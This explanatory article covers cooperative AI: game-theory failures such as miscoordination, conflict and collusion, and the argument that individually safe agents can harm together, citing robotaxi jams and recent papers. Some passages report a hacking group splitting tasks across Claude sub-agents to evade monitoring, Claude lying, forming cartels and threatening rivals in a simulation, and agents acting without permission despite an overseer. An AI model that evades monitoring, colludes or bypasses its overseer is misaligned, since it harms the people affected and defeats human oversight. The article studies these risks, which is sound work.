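# Why cooperation between AI systems matters for safety

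## What cooperation between AI systems means, and how it fails

AI systems cooperate when they act together in a way that serves each system's goals better than ignoring the others would. Cooperative AI, the research field that studies this, got its name in 2020 and relies heavily on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. The field matters for safety because systems from different makers now interact, and their combined behaviour can cause harm even when none of them is defective.

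A small meeting of this kind took place in Austin, Texas, on 25 October 2026, according to 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street [VIDEO]*. Three companies run driverless taxis in the city: Waymo, the Amazon subsidiary Zoox, and Tesla with its Cybercab. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") describes a bystander's video in which a Waymo and a Zoox come nose to nose in a narrow street with parked cars along both sides, while a Cybercab is stuck behind one of the parked cars. The Zoox backs up a little at a time until another parked car stops it. The Waymo keeps edging forward, although there is room to pass beside the Zoox. The video ends before anyone gets out. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reports in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) that the Cybercab reversed, so the details are uncertain. It adds that each fleet runs its own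 driving software and that cars of different brands cannot communicate with one another.

### Agents, games and payoffs

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as getting a passenger across town. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. For example, a policy might include "If the car ahead backs up, creep forward", even if nobody ever wrote that down.

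Game theorists call a situation a *game* if each agent's result depends on the others' actions as well as its own. An agent's *payoff* is a number that measures how well an outcome serves its goal. Saying that an agent "prefers" one outcome to another means only that the first gives it a higher payoff.

An *equilibrium* is a set of actions, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own action. A *Pareto improvement* is a switch from one outcome to another that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible. An equilibrium need not lie on the frontier, and a game can have more than one equilibrium. Two small games show how agents can end up worse off in each case.

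### Choosing a side of the road

Two cars, A and B, approach each other on a road without markings. Each can keep left or right, and they pass safely if both make the same choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, since a car that switches sides alone drops from 1 to 0. They are also equally good, so the payoffs alone don't favor either one. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B keeping right. Keeping right gives A an average of *p*, and keeping left gives it 1 − *p*, so A does best to keep right whenever *p* is above one half. Now suppose A has met only cars that keep right, and B only cars that keep left. Each makes the choice its experience supports, so they fail to match and both get 0. If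 neither has any experience and both pick at random, they match half the time.

The cars lack a *convention*, which is one of several equally good ways to act that works only if everyone follows the same one. Detecting this problem requires cross-play, which tests an agent with independently developed partners. Tests with copies of the agent miss the problem because the copies share its habits.

Purely competitive games are easier to design for in this respect. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. A company can therefore build a very strong chess program without knowing who it will play. On the unmarked road, neither side guarantees a car the payoff of 1. If it picks a side by tossing a coin, it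 gets an average of one half against any partner, which is the most it can guarantee.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Hammond and colleagues also give a low-stakes example of a different problem. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. If two users each have such an assistant, cooperating means booking one table, and defecting means booking one at every restaurant. The illustrative payoffs below make this a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game named after a story in which two suspects can each get a lighter sentence by informing on the other.

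| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in either case, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, the only outcome where neither can do better by changing alone. Yet mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, since each would get 3.

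Communication helps far less in the prisoner's dilemma than in coordination problems such as driving on the road. When agents have the same preferences, one can announce its action and the rest can follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. In the prisoner's dilemma, even if B announces that it will make only one booking, A still earns more by booking everything, and B earns more by breaking its word.

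The argument for defection assumes that A's choice has no bearing on B's, which can be doubtful for AI systems. Two assistants that run on the same model may nearly always make the same choice. Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists think each should then treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. If *s* is the probability that the two choose alike, cooperating yields 3*s* on average, and defecting yields *s* + 5(1 − *s*), or 5 − 4*s*. By this reasoning, cooperating is better when *s* exceeds 5/7, about 71%. Other decision theorists reject this reasoning because A's choice does not cause B's.

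### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Games differ in how far the agents' goals agree. In a *common-interest game*, such as drivers choosing which side of the road to use, all agents rank the outcomes identically. In a *mixed-motive game*, their interests partly agree and partly clash. The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game called a *social dilemma*, in which the choice that is best for each agent leaves all of them worse off than if they had cooperated. *Constant-sum games*, such as chess, are at the opposite extreme from common-interest games. Their payoffs always add up to the same total, so one side can gain only what the other loses.

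Hammond and colleagues classify failures by this scale and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. If people want cooperation and the agents have the same goal, the failure is *miscoordination*, in which the agents fall short of the best joint result because their actions do not fit together. If people want cooperation but the agents' goals differ, the failure is *conflict*, which covers any outcome in a mixed-motive game that lies off the Pareto frontier. Both are *cooperation failures*. If people do not want the agents to cooperate, as in a market or when one AI system checks another's work, the failure is *collusion*. Cooperation failures cannot occur in constant-sum games, because the two sides have nothing to gain jointly.

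This sense of "conflict" is broader than the everyday one. It includes wars and lawsuits, but also the slow depletion of a shared fishery in which nobody threatens anybody. It is narrower in one respect, because it covers waste but not unfairness. When A defects and B cooperates in the table above, A gets 5 and B gets 0. A has exploited B, but the definition doesn't count this as conflict because the outcome lies on the frontier, where any change that helps B makes A worse off.

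Advances in AI may also affect these kinds of failure differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, although they think it may still present risks in the near term. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion. In those cases, the agents' goals differ from the result people want, and more capable agents may do more harm in pursuing them.

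### Hard cases

Two agents that want the same prize, which only one can win, have different goals on this definition. Their goals are symmetric, but they rank the outcomes in opposite order, whereas two members of a team that wins or loses together rank them identically. Rivalry over a prize is not automatically a conflict in the technical sense. If the prize is worth 10 and one agent takes it without a struggle, no other outcome would make one agent better off without making the other worse off. If each instead spends 4 on a struggle that it has an even chance of winning, each can expect 5 − 4 = 1. A coin toss would have given each an expected 5, so the struggle is a conflict because of the wasted effort.

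The Austin jam is close to the boundary between miscoordination and conflict. Strictly speaking, the cars have different goals, because each has its own trip to complete and gains a little by going first. But Hammond and colleagues treat two autonomous vehicles on one road as having approximately the same goal, since both would lose far more in a collision than either could gain by getting slightly ahead. On that reading, the jam was miscoordination. "Conflict" becomes a better description as the cars have less to lose from a standoff and more to lose from giving way.

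It may also have been partly neither, if one car misperceived the other. One commenter cited by World Journal guessed that the Waymo mistook the front of the Zoox for its rear and was simply following the car ahead. Miami New Times' *Waymo standoff blocks Miami Beach intersection* describes a clearer example of a fault in a single system, in which a Waymo got stuck on a Florida causeway and held up at least a dozen cars. This was not a failure of cooperation, because the car would have been just as stuck on an empty road. In the standoff in the headline, two Waymos sat motionless at an intersection until one turned right and traffic moved again. If each was waiting for the other, this was a brief miscoordination between cars from the same company.

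It is sometimes unclear whether an encounter was really between two AI agents. On 27 December 2024, a Waymo robotaxi turning right in West Hollywood hit a Serve Robotics sidewalk delivery robot. According to TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), the Waymo had braked hard and made contact at 4 miles per hour, and neither machine was damaged. Serve confirmed that a remote supervisor was controlling its robot at the time, as was the company's practice at intersections, so a human directed at least part of what the robot did.

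When two sellers face a prisoner's dilemma over prices, "cooperate" means keeping the price high and "defect" means undercutting. Mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement for the sellers, but their buyers pay for it, and the payoffs do not include the buyers. People want sellers to compete, so here the 3, 3 outcome is a failure, known as collusion. Equal prices alone do not prove collusion, because hard competition also drives prices together, at a lower level. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will apply to AI agents, whose communication can take forms very unlike human communication, and they note that it may be hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm.

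### What "learned" adds

Engineers can write cooperation into a system as a fixed protocol. For example, when two cars meet in a street too narrow for both, a rule might require them to exchange registration numbers and the one with the lower number to back up. Anyone can work out in advance which car will move. But every maker has to adopt the same rule and give its cars a way to exchange the numbers. According to 快科技, the Austin fleets have no way to do this.

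A *learned* agent gets its behaviour from training. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy to make actions that tended to bring high reward more likely. When several agents learn together, each adapts to partners that are also changing, and it can be hard to tell whose action produced a good or bad result.

A *large language model* is first trained to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Developers then commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes this as making the model more likely to produce outputs that human raters would judge helpful. A *language-model agent* uses such a model to make its decisions and can use tools or send messages. How it treats another agent depends on the training text, the ratings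 and the instructions it receives, and there may be no line of code that states its rule for cooperating.

Learned cooperation needs no prior agreement between makers, which is a large practical advantage, but it is shaped by the partners in the training data. Discussing the Austin jam in *First Robotaxi Triell*, Herger (2026) argues that developers trained robotaxis to cope with erratic human drivers, and the cars now meet other robotaxis that are erratic in a different way. This is one commentator's interpretation, not a finding from the companies' logs, but one would expect this kind of failure from the road table.

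### Cooperation failure and misalignment

Most discussion of AI safety is about alignment, which Delaney and colleagues define as making AI systems act as their developer intends. In the broader sense used here, an agent is misaligned if it does not do what its principal wants. Misalignment is a problem between one system and the people it acts for, whereas a cooperation failure is a problem between systems.

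Alignment and cooperation can each occur without the other. Each restaurant assistant in the prisoner's dilemma does what serves its own user best, given what the other assistant does, and both users end up worse off than they needed to be. This is the basis for the claim that aligned systems can still do harm together, which needs its own argument. Misaligned agents can also work together well, and if they do so against the wishes of the people who deployed them, Hammond and colleagues also count that as collusion. They don't count a risk as multi-agent if it could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, which excludes the Waymo on the causeway.

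### Where the field came from

Researchers had studied groups of interacting agents for decades before cooperative AI had a name. Most studied either teams with a single shared goal or pure contests such as Go and poker, which left out the mixed-motive games that make up nearly all real dealings between people or firms. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field to study the problems of cooperation as a class. Its practical aims were to build agents with the capabilities that cooperation needs and to build tools that foster cooperation among machines, humans or both. The capabilities they named were understanding, communication, cooperative commitments and institutions. They described the field as an "independent bet" on bringing existing areas of research into conversation, not simply the sum of those areas.

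The largest AI companies were slow to research multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and placed none of them under multi-agent safety. They left out unpublished work and assigned each paper to a single category. DeepMind had published on multi-agent interaction more generally.

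The report by Hammond and colleagues followed in February 2025. Its 44 authors included Edward Hughes, who had also worked on the 2020 paper. The report shifted the focus from the capabilities that cooperation needs to how cooperation breaks down, and it covered collusion, which the earlier agendas had left aside. Much of it was a forecast, and the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in *New Report*, its announcement of the work, that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged.

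## The argument that individually safe systems can do harm together

Developers mostly test AI systems one at a time. The case for worrying about cooperation is that every system could pass such a test and the group could still do harm. It comes down to five premises:

1. Agents with different principals will share environments.
2. In those environments, good behaviour by each agent does not ensure a good joint outcome.
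3. Training agents separately does not by default make them cooperate.
4. The resulting harm can be severe, and it can arrive faster than people can correct it.
5. Developers can build the ability to cooperate into agents before deploying them.

Premises 1 to 3 support the modest conclusion that nothing guarantees a good outcome when separately built agents interact. They don't establish how often things go wrong, which only experiments and incidents can show. Premise 4 makes this a safety problem rather than a nuisance. Someone could accept the first four premises and still reject premise 5 because they think nobody can do much about the danger in advance.

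### Different principals, shared environments

Hammond and colleagues expect competition to make AI agents interact more often. Agents that adapt and act on their own have an advantage over those that wait for a person, so firms have a reason to deploy them. As more firms do so, their agents encounter each other more. When Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025, groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare, but some already traded assets worth millions of dollars or recommended actions to military commanders.

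Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, reached the same premise from the opposite starting point. They imagine one organisation with one powerful AI system and ask how long that arrangement would last. Outsiders would want a share of control because the system would matter so much. Its creators might disagree about how to use it, especially if they had never expected to succeed. They could also make money by selling copies, and rival laboratories that saw what the system could do would try to build their own. Critch and Krueger's resulting "multiplicity thesis" is that soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, there will be incentives for many people to delegate to many systems.

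Having one company run every system would prevent some of these failures, but not all. A single operator of every robotaxi in Austin could decide centrally which car backs up, but agents from the same maker can still work for different principals. A company that has trained a model can run millions of copies of it, and its customers may be competitors. If two rival shops rent the same model to set their prices, each copy works for its own shop. Even a single principal may need several agents, because the work is in different places or too complex for one agent, or because the principal wants a backup. Those agents can miscoordinate too, as the two Waymos in Miami Beach may have done.

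Putting everything under one company also creates a different danger. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that many copies of a model may work in the same environment, such as a company's codebase, and that something in that environment could make them all misbehave at once. Still, control may not stay divided, because the multiplicity thesis rests on incentives that a determined government could override.

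### Why safety does not add up

A property *composes* if a group has it whenever every member has it. Premise 2 rests on the claim that safety often does not compose. Suppose one office agent can read confidential files but cannot send anything outside, and another can post to the web but cannot open the files. Neither can leak a file alone, but together they can if the first can pass text to the second.

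*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a deliberately simple formal proof of this pattern. If a forbidden capability requires two other capabilities at once, and two agents each hold only one of them, neither agent can reach the forbidden capability alone, but together they can. The smallest case needs three capabilities, and a model that only links capabilities in pairs cannot represent it. Engineers who check each component and then connect them therefore get no formal guarantee that the whole system is safe.

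In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude model for cyber espionage. According to Anderson, the group had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents, which let the group evade Anthropic's monitoring. The hackers combined the agents on purpose, so this was misuse and not a cooperation failure, but it shows how checks on individual agents can miss what the agents are doing together.

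Franco and Gershenson (2026) report a more sweeping result in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They model an agent as a language model that repeatedly requests programs for a computer to run, and they call a run of the agent unsafe if it ever requests a program from a dangerous set. One of their agents runs an arbitrary program and then, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is safe requires predicting whether the first program finishes, which no algorithm can do for every program. They also claim that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe in a group. If memory and running time are limited, safety is decidable in principle but still intractable.

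This is weaker support for premise 2 than it may seem. The impossibility already applies to a single agent, so it gives no special reason to worry about groups. It also concerns a method that would work for all possible agents, but an engineer only needs to know about the ones being deployed.

### Two agents that each accept correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) studies *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to let people oversee, change or shut it down. In its model, a single agent can act, wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. The human knows what the action is worth, but the agent has only an estimate. If the human always decides correctly, an uncertain agent does best to wait, because the human will stop the action when it would do harm.

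*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends this to several agents. Like the earlier paper, it allows for human mistakes. The human approves an action worth *u* with probability *e*^(*u*/β) / (*e*^(*u*/β) + 1), where a higher β means more mistakes. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. If the agent's estimate of *u* follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is willing to wait exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. With σ and β both equal to 1, the range is −0.5 to 0.5. Outside that range, the agent is confident enough to act or switch off without asking.

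In the example, two agents, A and B, each control one advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. An agent acts by launching its campaign in a way the manager cannot stop. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the joint profit is 0.4 times what A's campaign would earn alone plus 0.6 times what B's would. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 alone and the other's to lose 0.48. Both σ and β are 1. The table shows the profit each agent expects, with A's estimate first.

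| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **A waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **A switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own. If B is off, A expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, and the same is true for B if A is off. But if B waits, A does better by acting (0.41 against 0.39). Once A acts, B also does better by acting (0.10 against 0.03), and A then has no reason to return to waiting. The only equilibrium in which neither agent randomizes is for both to launch without permission.

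A launches because waiting would let the manager run B's campaign alone, which A expects to lose money. Yet by their own estimates, both agents would have done better if both had waited (0.39 and 0.40 instead of −0.10 and 0.10). The agents and the manager would all receive the same real profit, so the agents act like rivals only because they disagree about what the campaigns are worth.

The model has a single overseer, and the agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. Their estimates are fixed, and each knows the other's. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that communication or taking turns could help or make things worse. The result also depends on the manager making mistakes. If she always picked the best available option, giving her more options could never lower the profit, so waiting would never be worse than acting. The example also holds only narrowly, since the mean of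 0.48 is just under the limit of 0.5 and A gains only 0.02 by deviating.

Corrigibility does compose if the joint profit is the sum of the separate profits. The other campaign then adds the same amount to each of A's options, so it doesn't affect how they compare, and this holds for any number of agents. But a small bonus for running both campaigns can break this. Suppose the bonus is 0.15 and A expects its own campaign to earn 0.4. If B acts, A's campaign now adds an expected 0.55, which is over the limit, so A acts as well. Agrawal and colleagues report similar failures for several other ways of combining the profits. One lesson they draw is to design systems so that the agents' effects stay nearly separate.

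Rivalry between principals could make waiting harder still. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two nations whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each gets a payoff of 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. A system does better to act if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. The payoffs are invented, and the example is not an instance of the theorem.

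Someone might object that an agent which launches without permission, or books every table in town, was never safe, because a safe agent would take its effects on others into account. That is a reasonable use of "safe", but accepting it means accepting most of the argument. If safety includes how an agent treats other agents, nobody can establish it by testing the agent alone.

### Laws, traffic rules and exchanges

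Premise 2 faces a more practical objection. People with different goals share roads and markets every day, with traffic laws, contracts and stock exchanges to keep them from harming one another. AI agents will enter a world that already has these institutions. A contract can even solve the prisoner's dilemma. In the restaurant example, a fine of more than 2 for defecting would make cooperation the better choice whatever the other agent does.

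Hammond and colleagues agree that existing rules will cover some agents, and that tightly regulated settings may help agents work well. But they argue that the law on AI agents' contracts and on liability for the harm they do is underdeveloped, especially when agents operate with little human oversight. A fine works only if someone can detect the breach and identify who should pay. General rules also leave gaps, as when the robotaxis in Austin got stuck on a public street despite traffic laws.

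Failures between AI systems can also happen too quickly for people to negotiate a response. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that people can coordinate on technology without special technical tools. Scientists discovered in 1973 that certain industrial gases damage the ozone layer, and countries signed the treaty in 1987. Fourteen years was fast for diplomacy, but a failure between programs can take only minutes. As a counterexample, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices even though exchanges had rules.

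Institutions are therefore a partial answer to premise 2. They make a good outcome more likely when the rules fit the situation and someone can enforce them. The argument is strongest when agents are doing something new or acting too fast for enforcement.

### What separate training leaves out

Hammond and colleagues defend premise 3 by pointing to what training rewards. Agents with different principals may never have trained together, so each must generalise from the partners it had in training. If several ways of cooperating work equally well, separate training runs can settle on different ones. If the agents' interests clash, rewarding an agent for serving its own user gives it no reason to consider the other agents' users.

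Language models learn from human writing, which contains conventions, promises, apologies and compromises, so they might pick up a good deal of cooperation without anyone planning it. Models built from the same base may also predict one another more easily. But human writing also contains vengefulness and a tendency to see every interaction as a contest, and Hammond and colleagues suggest developers may need to train these traits out.

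Later training can also change the behaviour. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between AI-run businesses. Anthropic attributed this to the new training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for a later model, Opus 4.8. Cooperation therefore depends partly on which training a company chooses, and competition gives companies reasons to choose training that makes agents hard to exploit.

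Premise 3 is a claim about what happens by default, so examples of separately trained agents that cooperate well do not refute it. Refuting it would require showing that ordinary training reliably produces cooperation with unfamiliar agents, including when the stakes are high and interests conflict.

### Would more capable models work it out?

Perhaps the failures happen because the agents are not yet very capable. A more capable agent could predict what others will do, explain its plans and see that everyone loses from a standoff. If so, the failures will stop as AI improves, without special work on cooperation.

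This is a good objection when the problem is miscoordination. If an agent drives on the left where everyone else drives on the right, both it and everyone around it benefit when it learns the local convention. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become less common, except where agents must decide in a split second, or where communication takes too many resources or would reveal private information.

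In conflict and collusion, by contrast, the agents' own goals are the problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, a simple agent might cooperate by mistake, but a capable one can work out that defecting would serve it better. It can also defect on a larger scale, as when an assistant books every restaurant in town instead of two or three. The skills that help agents resolve misunderstandings can also help them find more effective threats or hide an agreement to raise prices. Hammond and colleagues say only that greater capability *may* lead to worse outcomes in these cases, and this is a theoretical argument, not a measured trend.

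A good counterargument is that more capable agents could search through more possible compromises, check that others are keeping an agreement, or act as mediators. Software may also be able to make promises that people cannot, for example by letting another agent inspect its code and confirm that it will cooperate. If agents could make such promises binding, they could escape the prisoner's dilemma without an outside authority. But the same ability would also let them commit to threats, and methods for building this kind of trust were still mostly theoretical when Hammond and colleagues wrote. They add that AI systems might solve human conflicts and then face more complicated ones of their own.

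*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, is more pessimistic. It argues that the pattern of who passes messages to whom matters more than the quality of each model. For example, changing the order in which models speak can change the result, and an early mistake can spread because later models accept it. It reports these problems across model families and sizes, and claims they get worse with larger models. That would cast some doubt even on the hopeful forecast for miscoordination, though other evidence on the effect of capability is mixed.

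### Speed and severity

The worry in premise 4 is older than the field. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene". They also imagine half of all people suddenly being able to think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power, and the institutions that normally keep such harms in check would have little time to respond.

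A sceptic can reply that the cooperation failures we know about are mostly small. Cars that block a street are annoying, but people can tow them away. People can also keep a human in charge of the most dangerous decisions, and the United States has introduced legislation to require human oversight of nuclear strategy. An AI adviser might even make a crisis safer, since it could consider more information than a tired official and report how uncertain it is.

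Human oversight takes time, and waiting can be a disadvantage when a rival doesn't wait. The payoffs in the cyber crisis example represent this disadvantage. A government might sincerely want its official to approve every action and still remove that step because it expects its rival to have done so. This pressure will be much stronger in some settings than in others. An online shop loses little by waiting an hour for approval, while a missile defence system may have only minutes to respond.

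Critch and Krueger also discuss Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious failures are to be expected in complex systems whose parts are tightly linked and affect one another quickly. They contrast it with studies of highly reliable organisations, which show that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without a disaster. But those organisations manage their own operations. When agents belong to rival companies or governments, there may be no single manager who can slow them all down.

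### Preparing before deployment

Critch and Krueger argue that it is wise to study how multiple people can safely delegate to multiple AI systems before the world becomes so unstable that people need the answer. They do not claim to know whether people will manage powerful AI systems well. Dafoe and colleagues' 2020 proposal for cooperative AI rested on a similar hope, that researchers could identify the skills and institutions cooperation requires and start building them.

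It is much less clear that this can work in time. Hammond and colleagues describe methods by which agents learn to reward one another for cooperating or to influence how others learn. As of early 2025, researchers had tested these methods mainly on simple agents in simple environments, and the methods had not really transferred to language-model agents. Some also require every agent to use the same learning algorithm, or someone to change every agent's goals, and neither is realistic when rival companies build the agents.

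Even a successful method could backfire, because agents that are better at working together may do so against people. Anderson describes the resulting trade-offs for developers, who want agents that cooperate without colluding, resist exploitation without escalating every dispute, and stick to their assigned task but still accept correction. Premise 5 is therefore the least secure of the five. It may be true of only some cooperative abilities, and the case for trying rests partly on the low cost of early research compared with the harm it might prevent.

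### From cooperation failure to catastrophe

Most cooperation failures are far from catastrophic. Critch and Krueger consider the most extreme kind, human extinction, and stress that they are describing what could happen, not forecasting it. They call AI technology *prepotent* if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it. Such technology could consist of several systems and could arise without anyone planning it. In one of their examples, a group deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and another group publishes an algorithm that supplies it. Each group could call its own decision reasonable, even though neither checked what the system could do with the algorithm added.

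The argument for expecting prepotent technology to be deadly is that people can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. We need oxygen, liquid water, food and moderate temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars. A large and unstoppable change to the planet would therefore probably kill us unless someone had taken great care to prevent that. This step is plausible, but it assumes that prepotent technology exists.

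In the most gradual route to harm, companies hand more and more of their work to AI, and fully automated companies outcompete the rest. The automated companies begin to mine, drill and manufacture for one another. They no longer need people's labour or custom, so people lose their bargaining power. Each company saves money by leaving its waste to others, as countries do with carbon emissions, until the damage threatens human life. Companies already delegate work to AI, and shared environmental damage is familiar, but an economy that can run without people, and that people cannot shut down, is conjecture. The companies might cooperate very well with one another, but they would have no arrangement among themselves to protect people.

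**Sudden cascade.** A failure could also spread quickly from one system to the next. The flash crash shows that interacting algorithms can disrupt a major market within a day. Hammond and colleagues expect advanced agents to move into energy management and transport networks, where an error in one system could trigger errors in others. To become a global catastrophe, the failure would have to spread across sectors, defeat the backups in each, and last long enough that people could not restore essential services. No known incident has come close, so the argument for this route depends on conjectures about how tightly future systems will be connected.

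**War.** Two military AI systems might each respond to the other's moves until their governments are in a war that neither wanted. Critch and Krueger cite the First World War as a case in which weapons had developed faster than leaders' understanding of how to use them. This route needs fewer new technologies than the others, because nuclear weapons already exist and companies already sell language-model tools for military planning. But it is conjecture that governments would give such systems real influence over the use of force, that the systems would escalate in real crises as they do in some simulations, and that the people in charge would follow their advice or fail to stop them in time. Even if all of this happened, the resulting war might not cause human extinction.

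## Agents with the same goal but different conventions, as in driving

Agents with the same goal should be the easiest to combine, because none gains by cheating the others. They can still fail if each has learned a different way to reach the goal. *Zero-shot coordination* means coordinating with an unfamiliar partner without prior agreement or practice together. Robotaxis from two companies have to do this when they meet on a street where the traffic rules don't settle who goes first.

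### The Cat and Dog game

Hengyuan Hu and colleagues devised a small game in 2021 that isolates the problem, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used it to test language models. Two players, Alice and Bob, sit on opposite sides of a wall and share one score. Alice sees an animal, which is a cat or a dog at random. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice changes the score. She can also remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which subtracts 5 points, or end the game at once for 1 point. If the game continues, Bob either guesses the animal or declines to guess and gets 0.5 points. A correct guess adds 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 10.

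The players can reach the best possible score of 10 only with a convention. Either "on means cat" or "on means dog" works, and the rules give the players no reason to prefer one. If Alice removes the wall, Bob is certain to be right, and they score 10 − 5 = 5.

Let *p* be the probability that Bob reads the light the way Alice means it. Signalling is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, on average. This beats the sure 5 only when *p* is above 0.75. Two strangers who each pick a convention at random match half the time and average 0, which is worse than ending the game at once. So Alice should remove the wall unless she has good evidence that Bob shares her convention. Once she has signalled, the sure 5 is no longer available, so Bob should guess whenever *p* is above 0.525.

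### How self-play produces private conventions

Developers often train agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Suppose that early in training, Alice happens to turn the light on for 60% of cats and 40% of dogs. When Bob sees the light, the animal is a cat 60% of the time, so guessing "cat" scores 2 on average and guessing "dog" loses 2. Training makes Bob more likely to guess "cat". The pair then scores more if Alice uses the light for cats more consistently, which makes Bob's guess correct more often. The two habits reinforce each other until the pair scores 10 in every game.

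If the early fluctuation had gone the other way, the pair would have learned the opposite convention and scored just as well. A developer who looks only at the training score can't tell which convention the agents learned, or even that they learned an arbitrary one. Two companies could each train a pair that scores perfectly, but if the pairs had learned opposite conventions and then swapped partners, the mixed pairs would lose 10 in every game.

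Cross-play between separately trained agents reveals this. Since an agent may be good in one role and bad in the other, Hayler and colleagues average over both ways of assigning the roles:

J(i, j) = ½ E[ J(π_i^1, π_j^2) + J(π_j^1, π_i^2) ]

Here π_i^1 is agent *i*'s policy in role 1 (Alice) and π_j^2 is agent *j*'s policy in role 2 (Bob). On the right-hand side, J is the average score that a pair of policies earns, and E averages over any randomness in how the agents produce their policies. Suppose that as Alice, agent *i* always removes the wall, and as Bob, it takes the 0.5 when it sees only a light. Agent *j* always signals as Alice and guesses as Bob. They score 5 when *i* is Alice and 0.5 when *j* is Alice, so J(i, j) is 2.75. Testing only the first arrangement would make *j* look like a safe partner.

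### Other-play

In 2020, an earlier paper by Hu and colleagues asked what designers could agree on in advance if their agents would later have to work together in games that nobody had yet specified. They couldn't agree on what the light means, because they wouldn't know that there was a light. But they could agree on a method of training. The method Hu and colleagues proposed is called *other-play*, and it works as follows:

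1. Identify the game's symmetries, which are ways to relabel it that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. Swapping "cat" and "dog" is one.
2. In each training game, choose a symmetry at random and apply it to the partner's policy. A partner that reads "on" as "cat" will read it as "dog" in about half the games.
3. Adjust the agent's policy to raise its average score across all these relabelled partners.

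Self-play maximises J(π^1, π^2), and other-play maximises the average of J(π^1, φ(π^2)) over the symmetries φ. In Cat and Dog, signalling earns 10 with half of the relabelled partners and −10 with the others, for an average of 0. Removing the wall earns 5 with all of them, so agents trained by other-play all learn to remove it.

Other-play can also lead agents to choose an option that looks worse. In a game with ten levers, two players score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of the first nine scores 1 point, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two agents from separate runs match only one time in nine. Agents trained by other-play choose the tenth, because no relabelling can confuse it with another lever.

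The method works only if somebody knows the game's symmetries and every designer adopts it. It also ignores the meaning of names, which people often use to coordinate. If one of nine equal levers had a big red arrow on it, most people would pull that one.

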